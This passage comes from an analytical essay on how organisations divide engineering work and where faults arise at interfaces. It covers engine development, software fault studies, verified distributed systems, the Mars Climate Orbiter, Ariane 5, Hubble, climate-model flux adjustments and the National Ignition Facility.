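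People also tend to work on the parts they know how to analyse. In the late 1970s, engineers at Perkin-Elmer, then the leading maker of aligners, compared their technology with the stepper, a new machine that exposed the wafer one area at a time. They accurately forecast the progress of individual components but did not foresee how better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would together give the stepper a decisive advantage. Careful forecasts for each component can make an analysis look complete even if nobody has studied how the components work together.

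Integration would expose many of these mistakes, so delaying it makes them more expensive to fix. Teams missed two strong interfaces on the PW4098, and both caused major setbacks. Because of the first, parts were overloaded in early development tests, and the company had to redesign them and rebuild the test engines. The second shortened the life of a critical component, which nobody discovered until the first engines were in service. Sosa and colleagues report that the second mistake cost substantially more to correct because it affected engines in production as well as those in testing.

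### How often organisations match their designs

A single engine programme cannot show how common such gaps are. In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether ties between people, such as communication, shared location and employment by the same firm, match the technical dependencies in their work. The hypothesis allows for influence in both directions. Managers may arrange people to suit a design, and designers may produce a design that suits how people are already arranged, as Conway argued. In 68 of the studies, researchers checked only whether the ties matched the dependencies.

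| Setting | Matched | Partly matched | Did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industries and firms | 35 | 11 | 4 |
| Open collaborative projects | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Most of the open projects produced software. In some, short-lived groups worked closely together on interdependent code, and in others a few core developers contributed to many modules. Colfer and Baldwin suggest that digital tools let such groups coordinate without the lasting ties a firm provides. They considered one of the ten non-matching studies flawed, but even without it, half of the remaining studies would contradict the hypothesis.

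The other studies asked how well organisations performed. Among firms and industries, 21 cases showed matched organisations doing well and 6 showed them doing poorly. Unmatched organisations did well in 13 cases and poorly in 10. In the remaining 20, a partial match worked well. (These figures add up to 70. The review's table gives a total of 64, but 70 is the number that fits its overall count of 142.)

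All ten of the unmatched organisations that did poorly had divided their work around a supposedly modular design before they knew all the ways in which its parts affected each other. Colfer and Baldwin call this mistake *premature modularisation*. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, Ford moved quickly to hand the design and testing of whole sections of its cars to suppliers, and the attempt failed. Hyundai took longer to find and resolve the dependencies between sections, and appeared to be succeeding when the review came out.

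A close match between a firm's organisation and its current design can also keep the firm from seeing or adopting a better arrangement, as happened to the aligner makers. The review includes five such cases. Another study in the review traced the grounding of two aircraft fleets to design flaws that arose because firms kept relying on working relationships from an earlier design.

### Knowing more than you make

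In a partial match, a firm outsources the work on a part but keeps enough knowledge to judge the result. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, studied this in aircraft engine control systems. They argue that deciding to buy a component should be separate from deciding to stop understanding it. Engine makers need the extra knowledge because the technologies in an engine advance at different speeds and nobody can predict every way the parts will affect each other. Prencipe (2000) found that this knowledge extended to the inner workings of outside suppliers' components. Without it, an engine maker could not properly specify, test or integrate what it bought.

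*Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System* (Mukai, 2014) shows that electronic controls came in gradually before the early 1980s, when, according to Brusoni and colleagues, the arrival of digital controls loosened the ties between engine makers and their suppliers. This complicates their account of what caused the change, but does not contradict the finding that engine makers kept knowledge of parts they no longer made.

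In their review, Colfer and Baldwin report 20 successes with partial matching and no failures. They attribute the absence of failures to the choice of subjects, since management researchers often look for best practice and so study successful firms. Other firms may have acquired the same broad knowledge and still failed.

### The case for leaving teams alone

Coordination takes time, and most pairs of teams have nothing to coordinate. The PW4098 had 54 component teams, so there were 54 × 53 = 2,862 ways for one team to consult another. Only 569 of these, about one in five, corresponded to a listed interface. If every team had questioned every other, four-fifths of the conversations would have been about components with no known direct connection. Some of those conversations would have uncovered interfaces missing from the list, but together they would have taken a lot of engineers' time.

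Most of the missed interfaces also did little harm. A missed weak interface typically caused a very small loss of performance or durability, although such losses can add up to significant repair costs over an engine's life of 25 to 30 years. The programme still set new industry standards for speed and cost of development. The number of missing conversations is therefore a poor measure of how badly a project is divided, because a few missed strong interfaces can matter more than a hundred weak ones.

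Separate teams can also explore more designs. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated designers improving a complex system, and compared divisions of the work that were finer or coarser than the system's real structure. When the divisions were too coarse, the designers searched little and settled early on inferior designs. A team that must judge each change by its effect on the whole system can try fewer changes than several teams working at once, and it may stop at the first design that no small change improves.

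Dividing the work too finely made the process unstable. Suppose one team designs a plug and another designs the socket, each in a small or large size, and they start with a small plug and a large socket. On Monday each team changes its part to match the other's, so the plug becomes large and the socket small. On Tuesday both teams change back. Each correction is sensible, but if the teams continue this way, the parts never fit. A single team responsible for both parts would have solved the problem on Monday by changing only one of them.

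In the simulation, overly fine modules were the worse of the two mistakes, because they could keep designers repeating changes without improving the system at all. This result comes from a model in which the real structure is known in advance, but Ford's experience and the other cases of premature modularisation suggest the same. When people do not yet know which parts of a problem depend strongly on each other, it is probably safer to start with a few large modules and divide them later.

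## What do engineering faults show about interfaces?

Researchers can use fault records from large engineering projects to see how often faults occur between modules. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined 387 software errors from the integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. She traced each safety-related error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the working process that had made the mistake likely.

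According to Adrian Colyer's 2017 summary of the paper, behavioural faults, in which a function was present but did the wrong thing, made up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. They outnumbered interface faults, in which the software interacted wrongly with another component. The remaining classes were missing operations and wrong values for a limit or condition. But assumptions about interfaces can also cause faults in the other classes. The missing operation was often a check that incoming data were reasonable, so the programmer had trusted whatever supplied the data.

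Lutz found that the interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other groups, often between programmers and systems engineers, and seldom from poor communication within a team. Sometimes nobody had documented how the hardware behaved. She advised managers "to modularize responsibility in a development project without modularizing communication". An article in NASA's magazine *ASK* (NASA, 2013) describes a later review that traced most of 130 root causes to poor understanding of "a function or interface" rather than to coding errors. The article concludes that interfaces are the whole problem, but the figure cannot show that because the category also includes functions.

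Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, asked developers at AT&T about the faults they had fixed in one release of a system with more than a million lines of code. They classed a fault as an interface fault if it involved something that a module used but that lay outside the module. Interface faults made up 49% of the design and coding faults but took 56% of the estimated effort to fix, so the average interface fault took about a third more effort than a fault inside a module. Of the faults whose underlying cause was an incomplete or missing requirement, about 80% were interface faults.

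These percentages are rough. About a third of the developers did not return the questionnaire, and those who did were recalling work from up to nine months earlier. Perry and Stieg sorted 22 types of fault into two groups, and put poor error handling and badly designed data structures in the interface group. Moving those types and a few similar ones to the other group would lower the interface share from 49% to about 41%. Studies that applied the same broad definition to other systems had found interface shares of 39% and 68%.

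### Proofs that depend on the network

Some programmers go beyond testing and use *formal verification*, in which they write a specification of what a program should do and a proof that it does so, and a computer checks every step of the proof. The result is a contract, as in assume-guarantee reasoning, because it holds only if the network, the disk and the rest of the program's surroundings behave as the programmers assumed.

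*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so it can continue working if one crashes. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping their copies consistent, and these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, writing tests, and using a tool that made the network and disk misbehave in ways that real ones can.

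| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer joining verified code to its surroundings | 11 | Server crashes if a request arrives in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | Tool approves incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | A server could carry out one request twice and still pass |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Five of the 11 bugs in the joining layer involved communication, three involved reading from or writing to disk, and three involved limits on memory or message size. Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang.

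One of the communication bugs was in Chapar, whose servers are meant to provide *causal consistency*. Roughly, anyone who can see an effect must also be able to see its cause. Fonseca and colleagues broke this guarantee with three users, A, B and C, each connected to a different server:

1. A stores the value "NA" under the name "key", then replaces it with "Request".
2. B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second name, "key-effect".
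3. The network delivers an extra copy of the message that carried A's first value, "NA".
4. The server that C uses checks whether it has already applied every update that this one depends on. It has, so it applies the old update again, replacing "Request" with "NA".
5. C reads "Reply" under the second name but "NA" under the first, and so sees the answer to a request that seems never to have existed.

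The algorithm in Chapar was designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, a basic internet protocol that can lose, repeat or reorder messages. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency is guaranteed if the network has the properties stated in their formal model. Their proof was correct, but nobody had ensured that the network had those properties.

A bug in Verdi shows how hard it can be to say which side of a boundary a fault is on. After one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others, another server crashed while preparing a list of the requests the first had missed. The crash happened in a function generated automatically from verified code. The proof established what the function would return, but not how much memory it would need. Fonseca and colleagues attributed the crash to exhausted memory and counted the bug among the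 11 in the joining layer, placing it in that layer's runtime, the software that executes the code.

Two of the bugs in the tools together disabled verification. IronFleet came with a 64-bit proof checker but 32-bit libraries, so the checker crashed on starting. The next program in the chain reported no errors, because it had received none, and then sent a second message saying that the checker had died. The build tool treated the first message as a completed check, stopped reading, and approved the code. It would have approved any program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

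IronFleet's developers disputed one of the two specification bugs. The researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that stops a server from carrying out a repeated request a second time, and the altered program still passed verification. With such a change, a request to add one to a counter could add two. The developers said they had known about the gap and that the property they had proved, *linearizability*, did not, as they understood it, rule out repetition. The researchers replied that most people writing applications for such a system would expect linearizability to rule it out. A customer who relied on that broader meaning would not have had the protection they expected, even though the proof was correct.

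The absence of protocol bugs is a success for verification. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. In one year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs among 555 faults. They warn against comparing the totals, because those four systems are much larger products and the three verified ones are research prototypes. They say the joining layer fared worse because a single mistake is enough to cause a failure in unverified code, whereas a verified component fails only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the proof checker has a matching flaw that hides it. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its joining layer.

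The researchers also concluded that the bugs lay in the few hundred lines of connecting code, not in the much larger body of other software that each proof relied on, such as the operating system. The evidence for this is weaker because they excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the proof checker. Their testing toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they built it after finding the bugs, so this does not show how well it would work on another system.

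### Newton-seconds and pound-seconds

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because two programs on the ground used different units. Lockheed Martin had built the spacecraft and JPL was navigating it. Sunlight pressed unevenly on the orbiter, which used spinning wheels to keep from turning. It occasionally had to fire its thrusters to slow the wheels, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. A program called Small Forces calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

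The interface specification required newton-seconds, but Small Forces wrote pound-force seconds, which are about 4.45 times as large. The navigators' software therefore read a firing of 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, as 10 newton-seconds. The thrusters also fired far more often than the navigators had expected, so the errors accumulated over the nine-month flight. The navigators meant the orbiter to pass about 226 kilometres above Mars. Later calculations put its path at about 57 kilometres, below the minimum of 80 that engineers thought it could survive.

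The project had written this assumption down in its specification. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, quotes the investigation board's finding that the specification "was developed but not properly used" when the team built and tested Small Forces. The board also found no evidence of end-to-end testing. Both programs could run normally despite the mismatch, because a file of numbers has the same format in either unit.

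There was also some warning. Errors in the file format kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months of the flight. Within about a week of their first use, it was apparent that something was wrong with the figures for the thruster firings. Some navigators raised the discrepancy informally, but nobody reported it through the project's formal process, and it was still unresolved when the spacecraft reached Mars. The data were hard to interpret because the thrusters pushed the spacecraft mostly at right angles to the line between it and Earth, and the navigators could measure motion along that line much better than across it.

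### An assumption from the previous rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance depended on two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's motion using software from the older Ariane 4. One part of that software aligned the units before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight in case of a hold in the last seconds of the countdown, according to Easterbrook's (2005) lecture slides on the accident. On Ariane 5, it still ran after lift-off, although it served no purpose by then.

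The alignment software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that could not hold anything above 32,767. The programmers had considered seven conversions that might overflow, but they left three unprotected, including this one, to keep the processor's workload below 80%. That was reasonable for Ariane 4, because analysis had indicated that the rocket could not physically produce so large a value. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast. If Ariane 4 had reached a value of 10,000 by a given moment, for illustration, Ariane 5 would have reached 50,000, which is above the limit.

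When the number overflowed, the unit shut itself down. Its designers had assumed that any such error would come from a random hardware fault, so the sensible response would be to switch to the other unit. But the other unit ran the same software on the same data and had already failed for the same reason. The unit that had just shut down sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit, and the rocket veered off course and began to disintegrate. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp include the flight among their historical examples of a common-cause failure in software. Even programs written independently by different people can fail together.

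Each module did what its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, found the same pattern in almost all software-related aerospace accidents. The software behaved as designed, but the design was unsafe for the system as a whole, according to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of her work. Testing the reference unit against its own specification would not have helped, because the project's partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of it.

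The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that several contractors had agreed on which conversions to protect, so the assumption about velocity was not entirely hidden. But the source code did not include the reason for their decision, and an outside reviewer was unlikely to find it in the large body of project documents. Engineers also thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Their caution was reasonable, but the software had worked well only under Ariane 4's flight conditions.

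### The more accurate instrument

When NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in 1990, its 2.4-metre main mirror had the wrong shape. Perkin-Elmer had polished the mirror very smooth about a decade earlier. Its engineers measured the shape with a *null corrector*, an optical device that produces a pattern of straight lines when a mirror has exactly the right shape. They polished until they saw that pattern.

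The corrector contained a lens that was 1.3 millimetres out of position. Technicians had set the spacing with a measuring rod and a laser. The laser was supposed to reflect from the end of the rod, but it reflected from a cap over the end, where a patch of non-reflective coating had come off. The adjustment then seemed to need more travel than the device allowed, so the technicians inserted spacers to make up the difference. The engineers then polished the mirror very accurately to the wrong curve. Its edge was too flat by about two thousandths of a millimetre, enough to blur every image.

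Two other devices showed the error. One was a simpler corrector made from lenses, which the engineers used to measure the middle of the mirror, and the other was an instrument for checking the main null corrector. According to the board that investigated the failure, led by JPL director Lew Allen, the engineers discounted both results because they considered these devices less accurate than the null corrector.

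When two instruments disagree, it's normally right to trust the better one, but only if the cruder one's inaccuracy could explain the difference. Suppose a laboratory balance accurate to a hundredth of a gram and a kitchen scale accurate to ten grams disagree by half a kilogram about a bag of flour. The kitchen scale's inaccuracy can't explain that, so one of the two must be faulty, and it may be the balance. The Hubble error was easily large enough for the cruder tests to detect. The same null corrector had also guided the polishing and certified the result, so the engineers had only one source of evidence where they might have counted two. NASA did not test the whole telescope for focus on the ground, partly because that would have been expensive. Astronauts fitted correcting optics in December 1993.

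### What a written list can and cannot catch

These accidents and the Chapar bug involve different combinations of unstated assumptions, stated but unchecked assumptions, and dismissed evidence against an assumption.

| Case | Assumption | Written down? | Checked? | Evidence against it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Pushes are in newton-seconds | Yes, in the interface specification | No | Odd figures in the navigation data |
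| Ariane 5 | The velocity value stays below the limit | Only in documents for the old rocket | For the old rocket only | None that the board reported |
| Hubble | The null corrector is correctly assembled | Implicit in relying on it | Yes, but the results did not count | Two disagreeing instruments |
| Chapar | The network delivers messages reliably | Yes, in the formal model | No | UDP's known behaviour |

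Of the four cases, Ariane 5 comes closest to an unstated assumption. If the reused software had come with a contract stating the permitted range of velocities, the new rocket's engineers could have checked their trajectory against it. But writing the assumption down would not have helped with the orbiter, which already had a contract, or with Chapar, whose assumption was already part of a computer-checked model. In those two cases, someone needed to compare the written claim with what the neighbouring module did. At Perkin-Elmer, people had made the comparison and had the right result, but no rule required anyone to explain a large disagreement before work continued.

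The remedies also require very different amounts of work. An engineer could have found the orbiter's unit mismatch by calculating one thruster firing by hand, but nobody can list every assumption behind a rocket. It therefore makes sense to start with the claims already written down, although this will miss any that nobody has thought of.

The engineers in these cases did not face a problem that nobody could solve. They knew how to convert pounds to newtons, protect a number from overflow and position a lens. Once they had found each fault, the repair was straightforward in principle, even if it was expensive. None of the faults was a relocation in that sense. They show that a false assumption can survive competent work on both sides of an interface and years of review, but they don't show how often an assumption turns out to be impossible to satisfy.

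### Why fault records do not give a rate

The stage at which engineers look for faults affects the kinds they find, so adding up the studies cannot show that about half of all faults occur at interfaces. Suppose programmers make 100 faults, 80 inside modules and 20 at interfaces. Tests of separate modules catch 90% of the faults inside modules but only 10% of those at interfaces, leaving 8 inside modules and 18 at interfaces when integration begins. If integration testing finds them all, interface faults make up 69% of the faults it records, although they were only 20% of the faults the programmers made.

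If the module tests improve and catch 99% of the faults inside modules, less than one of those faults will remain on average, and the interface share of all remaining faults will rise to about 96%, even though the programmers have made no more interface mistakes than before. Formal verification is in effect an extremely thorough module test, so a high share of the remaining bugs in Verdi and Chapar should lie outside the verified code even if the programmers wrote the joining layer with ordinary care. Knowing this share still helps someone decide where to look next.

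Lutz drew all her errors from integration and system testing, which exist to find interface faults. Perry and Stieg had some records from tests of separate portions of their system, but none from design and coding, when developers fixed problems informally. Their figure of 49% is therefore a share of the faults that survived until testing. They acknowledged that records from the whole process would give a much more accurate picture.

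Faults found after launch give a partial check. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski compared 326 reports from the testing of the two Mars Exploration Rovers with 189 of the most critical reports from seven spacecraft in flight. People had discovered a new requirement or misunderstood an existing one in 65 of the testing reports (20%) and 25 of the flight reports (13%). In testing, new requirements came most often from subtle dependencies among software components or between software and hardware. In flight, the critical ones came from rare events and failing hardware, as they had reported earlier in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*.

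Integration testing could explain that shift if it removes many of the interface faults and leaves problems that testers could not easily reproduce. The shift may also have other causes, since the two sets came from different spacecraft and only the flight reports had been filtered for severity. Some interface problems did survive into flight. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it, the reverse of what most people would guess.

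A count of faults also gives a harmless one the same weight as a disaster. *Persistent Software Errors*, a 1981 paper by Robert Glass, points out that errors that escape review and testing can be the most expensive, mainly because they leave people with an unusable or unsafe system. JPL caught the Voyager and Galileo errors in testing, while a single overflow destroyed Ariane 5. A project manager would want to know the expected cost of each kind of fault, which depends on how often it occurs and how much damage it does.

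Accident investigators examine damage closely but select their cases even more narrowly. A bulletin from NASA (2023) covers 55 high-impact aerospace software failures and attributes 40% of the errors to missing code, including code for requirements nobody had identified. Since all 55 were failures, the bulletin cannot show how many successful missions flew with similar gaps. Inquiries can also be incomplete accounts of the failures themselves. Leveson found several accident reports in which investigators blamed the software but never examined how it was developed.

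Accident reports can show how often failed projects had unchecked interface assumptions, but not how often successful projects had them. Ariane 4 flew successfully with practically the same software as Ariane 5, including the unprotected conversion. If investigators examined successful projects as thoroughly as failed ones, they would probably find many assumptions that nobody had checked and that happened to be true. Suppose nine in ten failed projects had an unchecked interface assumption. That would be strong evidence of a warning sign if only one in ten successful projects had one, but if nine in ten did, it would not show that such assumptions make failure more likely.

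The study of the Pratt & Whitney engine came closer to supplying both, because its experts listed the interfaces without waiting for a failure, and most of the interfaces the teams had missed did little harm.

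## What happened when large science projects joined their parts?

The unit mismatch behind the loss of NASA's Mars orbiter was easy to correct once engineers had found it. When large science projects join their parts, they sometimes find a mismatch that nobody yet knows how to remove. Climate modellers dealt with one by adding a correction where two models met. Laser fusion physicists relied on simulations to combine pieces of physics they had tested separately. Geneticists on the Human Genome Project marked the regions their method could not read and finished the rest.

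### An ocean and an atmosphere that disagreed

In the 1980s, climate researchers had separate computer models of the atmosphere and the ocean. They needed both to estimate how fast the world would warm, because the surface warms more slowly if the sea mixes heat quickly into its depths. Several groups therefore coupled the models so that they exchanged heat, fresh water and the push of the wind at the sea surface.

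The modellers had tested each model with observations in place of its neighbour. They ran the atmosphere above a sea fixed at its observed temperatures, so it could hardly get the temperature near the surface badly wrong. They ran the ocean under a formula that pulled its surface back towards the observed temperature:

H = k(T_observed − T_model)

Here H is the heat entering the sea, and k sets how strongly the formula pulls the model's temperature towards the observed one. Shackley, Risbey and colleagues (1999), in *Adjusting to Policy Expectations in Climate Change Modeling*, point out that this formula cannot give both the right temperature and the right flow of heat. If the model's temperature matches the observations, H is zero, although the real sea is gaining or losing heat almost everywhere. A good match on temperature was therefore poor evidence about the flow of heat, and the two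 models would have to agree on that flow.

Suppose that in one patch of tropical ocean, the ocean model needs 100 watts per square metre to stay at the observed temperature, but the atmosphere model supplies only 60. Each model seems sound when run alone. Once they are coupled, the shortfall of 40 watts per square metre would cool the top 50 metres of water by about six degrees in the first year if nothing else made up the difference. Real coupled models drifted away from the present climate in this way, and the drift could be larger than the warming they simulated from greenhouse gases.

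A *flux adjustment* supplies the missing 40 watts. At the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) in Princeton, modellers ran the atmosphere and ocean models separately and averaged the heat and moisture flows in each, over the last 10 years of the atmosphere run and the last 500 of the ocean run. They then added the difference between the two averages to the coupled model for each place and season, in the same way every year. Seven of 17 coupled models in use in the mid-1990s had such adjustments. Some groups instead let their models drift, ran them once with rising greenhouse gases and once without, and subtracted one result from the other.

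The inventors of the method argued in 1988 that a constant adjustment would also cancel in such a subtraction, so it would not affect the simulated change in climate. They assumed the adjustments would be small, but the adjustments were often as large as the flows themselves. When modellers removed them from the GFDL model, its large-scale Atlantic overturning circulation collapsed.

A constant correction can also hide an error that matters only when the climate changes. If an atmosphere model has too little low cloud, too much sunlight reaches the ocean. A flux adjustment can remove the surplus heat so that today's temperatures look right. But real cloud may thicken or thin as the world warms, while the adjustment stays the same. One modeller made this argument to Shackley and colleagues, and thought flux adjustments were a good way to "delay the moment we will have to face this issue".

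For years nobody had run one full model under one scenario both with and without adjustments. Gregory and Mitchell (1997) did so in *The climate response to CO2 of the Hadley Centre coupled AOGCM*, and the model warmed about 30% less without the adjustments. The geographical pattern was similar, so the adjustments had not grossly distorted the result, but 30% is a large error for a term that was supposed to cancel.

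### Pragmatists and purists

Shackley and colleagues based their study largely on 19 climate modellers' answers to questions sent out in 1995. They found the modellers mostly agreed on the arguments for and against flux adjustments but disagreed about whether the separate models were good enough to couple at all. "Pragmatists" thought they were, and used adjustments to go ahead with projections. "Purists" pointed to errors of up to 50% in how much heat the atmosphere models carried towards the poles, and wanted to leave the drift visible as a clue to what was wrong.

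The pragmatists had good reasons for using adjustments. One said that waiting for perfect models would leave estimates of climate change to cruder methods. Another had to advise governments, and could not refuse to do so just because an adjustment might be hiding errors. Adjustments also saved a great deal of computing. At one centre that did not use them, modellers spent more than a year tuning their coupled model. But none of the centres that replied had tested the assumption that an adjusted model would respond to small changes as the real climate does, and some modellers doubted that such a test was possible.

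Modellers discussed flux adjustments openly in technical papers but were wary of publicising them. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, met in Madrid in late 1995, an industry lobby group asked for a box on the adjustments in the technical summary. The scientists present argued that this would overemphasise the issue, and they prevailed. Shackley, who attended, thought they were reluctant to give political opponents something to exploit. Their reluctance is understandable, but it meant that readers of the summary were less likely than modellers to know how much the projections relied on the adjustments.

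Modellers gradually stopped using flux adjustments as the component models improved. By 1999, a model from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado and one from Britain's Hadley Centre could run for centuries without them and keep surface temperatures stable. The sea's saltiness still drifted steadily in both, and the American group stopped its run after 300 years because the ocean circulation would eventually have moved far from today's. The IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 recorded that some models could also do without water adjustments for several centuries, and by its 2007 report most models used no adjustments.

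Modellers could at least measure the adjustments, unlike a completely hidden error. Groups plotted the size of the adjustments for successive versions of a model to see whether it was improving. These plots could make a model look better than it was, because averaging around a circle of latitude lets errors of opposite sign cancel. One British model looked much better on such a plot at higher resolution, but in many regions the adjustment was still about as large as the flow it corrected.

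### Can anyone tell which module is wrong?

Removing the adjustments did not make climate models modular in Simon's sense. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that researchers can test a complex climate model only as a whole, and that working out why it behaves as it does is extremely difficult or even impossible. They blame what they call *fuzzy modularity*. A climate model has separate pieces of code for processes such as clouds, sea ice and ocean mixing, but these interact so much that nobody can trace an error in the result to one of them. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds that ordinary modelling practice makes this worse. When modellers tune one module to make the whole model look right, they may be compensating for a mistake in another.

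Shackley and colleagues report that modellers adjust the parts of a climate model to each other over years, so replacing one part with a better one often makes the whole model worse. For example, if the clouds reflect too much sunlight and the sea ice reflects too little, the two errors can cancel. Correcting only the clouds then makes the model too warm.

But modellers can trace errors to their causes. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, argues that they already do, and that comparing many models from different institutions is a bigger obstacle than the complexity of any one model. In 2022, Jiang Zhu and colleagues traced an error in the American model CESM2. The model warmed by more than 5°C in the long run when carbon dioxide doubled, more than most other evidence suggested, and its simulated ice age was far too cold. They tested different versions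 of the cloud code in the model and found that the excessive cooling came from new routines for cloud droplets and ice. Removing an inappropriate limit on the number of ice crystals and calculating the cloud processes in shorter time steps eliminated most of the excess cooling. The revised model warmed by about 4°C when carbon dioxide doubled.

Dividing the model into modules let Zhu and colleagues swap the cloud code. But to see the fault, they had to run the whole model and compare it with evidence from a climate very different from today's. *Fixing High-ECS Models* asks whether such piecemeal repair can work in general for models that warm too much. One success does not settle that, but it counts against the claim that nobody can ever locate an error.

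### Predicting a fusion burn

The National Ignition Facility at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California fires 192 laser beams into a *hohlraum*, a metal can about a centimetre long. The inside of the can turns the light into X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a capsule about two millimetres across, driving the rest of its shell inwards to compress a fifth of a milligram of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. If the centre becomes hot and dense enough, fusion begins there and heats the surrounding fuel until the burn spreads, which is called *ignition*. The National Ignition Campaign began in 2005 and, according to *Progress towards ignition on the National Ignition Facility*, aimed to release five to ten times as much energy as the laser delivered.

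Nobody had achieved ignition in a laboratory, so the campaign's confidence came from simulations. A presentation called *The Development of Indirect Drive ICF* justified this confidence by saying that physicists had checked their codes against more than three decades of experiments on smaller lasers. Those experiments covered separate pieces of the problem, such as how a hohlraum makes X-rays or how ripples grow on an accelerating surface, but the codes had to combine the pieces at a scale that no earlier laser could reach.

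In *NIF Ignition* (2005), the outside advisers Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues judged that success in the first ignition attempts, then due in 2010, was possible but unlikely. They warned that small unfavourable changes in a few calculated quantities would prevent ignition at the planned starting energy, and they listed system integration among the remaining risks. They also recommended a standing review committee. *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2010 report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, found that the laboratory had taken four years to set one up.

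The simulations were also divided into parts. Clark, Hinkel and colleagues explain in *Detailed Implosion Modeling of DT-Layered Experiments on the National Ignition Facility* (2012) that a simulation of the whole experiment, from laser light to fusion, used too coarse a grid to follow small ripples on the capsule. To follow the ripples, modellers simulated the capsule alone and replaced the hohlraum with a chosen dose of X-rays. This X-ray "drive" was the interface between the two calculations.

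*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012), which summarised the judgement of outside reviewers, reported that by the summer of 2012 the laser and its instruments were working very well but the fuel was not igniting. Simulations had predicted that the designs then in use would ignite, or at least show substantial self-heating. The table combines the review's figures with the yields that Clark and colleagues reported later that year.

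| Quantity | Needed or simulated | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ignition measure | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Fuel density times thickness | Ignition requirement | 85% of it |
| Pressure in the fuel | Ignition requirement | A third to a half of it |
| Implosion speed | 370 km/s | Yield fell sharply above 300 km/s |
| Fusion yield, simulated without self-heating | Simulated yield | 16% of it on average |
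| Fusion yield, simulated with self-heating | Simulated yield | 8% of it on average |

Modellers had already corrected the interface before making the yield comparisons. The calculated drive did not reproduce the capsule's measured motion, so they multiplied it by a factor that changed during the shot, a correction of up to 60%. Better data on how the capsule's shell, or ablator, behaves under pressure later reduced the correction to about 20%. Clark and colleagues said their tuned drive stood for "whatever hohlraum or ablator physics is not currently being captured" and was not an accurate picture of the X-rays in the hohlraum. To tune the drive for one fusion shot, they combined measurements from that shot and two others.

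With this correction, which worked much like a flux adjustment, the simulated capsule imploded at the right time and speed and reached roughly the right compression. The modellers had tuned the simulation to match these quantities, so the agreement was weak evidence that the physics was right. The simulated yield, which they had not tuned, was still wrong by a factor of 6 to 12.

### The tent

One large cause was the tent that joined the capsule to the hohlraum, a pair of plastic films at most 110 millionths of a millimetre thick that held the capsule in place. In 2012 Clark and colleagues represented the tent by making the capsule's shell slightly thicker where the films touched it, and their simulations suggested that the tent had very little effect on the final shape.

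That was a reasonable judgement of the film's direct effect. Hammel, Tommasini and colleagues (2016), in *Simulations and Experiments of the Growth of the "Tent" Perturbation*, calculated that the initial disturbance was about a tenth of the size of ordinary roughness on the capsule and should have been negligible. But the X-rays make the film explode. It collides with the material streaming off the capsule, sends out a pressure wave and starts a swirling motion near the line where the film leaves the surface. As the capsule accelerates, the resulting ripple grows until the shell's thickness varies by about 40%. A jet of cold fuel then shoots into the hot centre. In their simulation, a film 50 millionths of a millimetre thick, as the only flaw, cut the yield to 18% of that of a perfect implosion.

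To see this happen, Hammel and colleagues needed a grid with cells about a millionth of a millimetre across in the shell, far finer than usual. For most tent thicknesses, X-ray images of imploding capsules showed ripples close to those in the simulations. In *Three-dimensional simulations of low foot and high foot implosion experiments*, Clark, Weber and colleagues (2015) concluded that instability at the capsule's surface, particularly the tent's ripple, had dominated the campaign's shots. They also noted that some modellers had adjusted the laser beams in their simulations until the hot centre had the observed shape, but had left out the tent, which also changes that shape. Those simulations therefore reproduced the observed shape using the wrong X-ray pattern.

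Besides the tent, the causes included uneven X-rays, which squeezed the capsule out of shape, and shell material mixing into the fuel. The 2012 reviewers thought the most important problem was that the codes had become a poor guide to which experiment to try next.

### Ten more years to ignition

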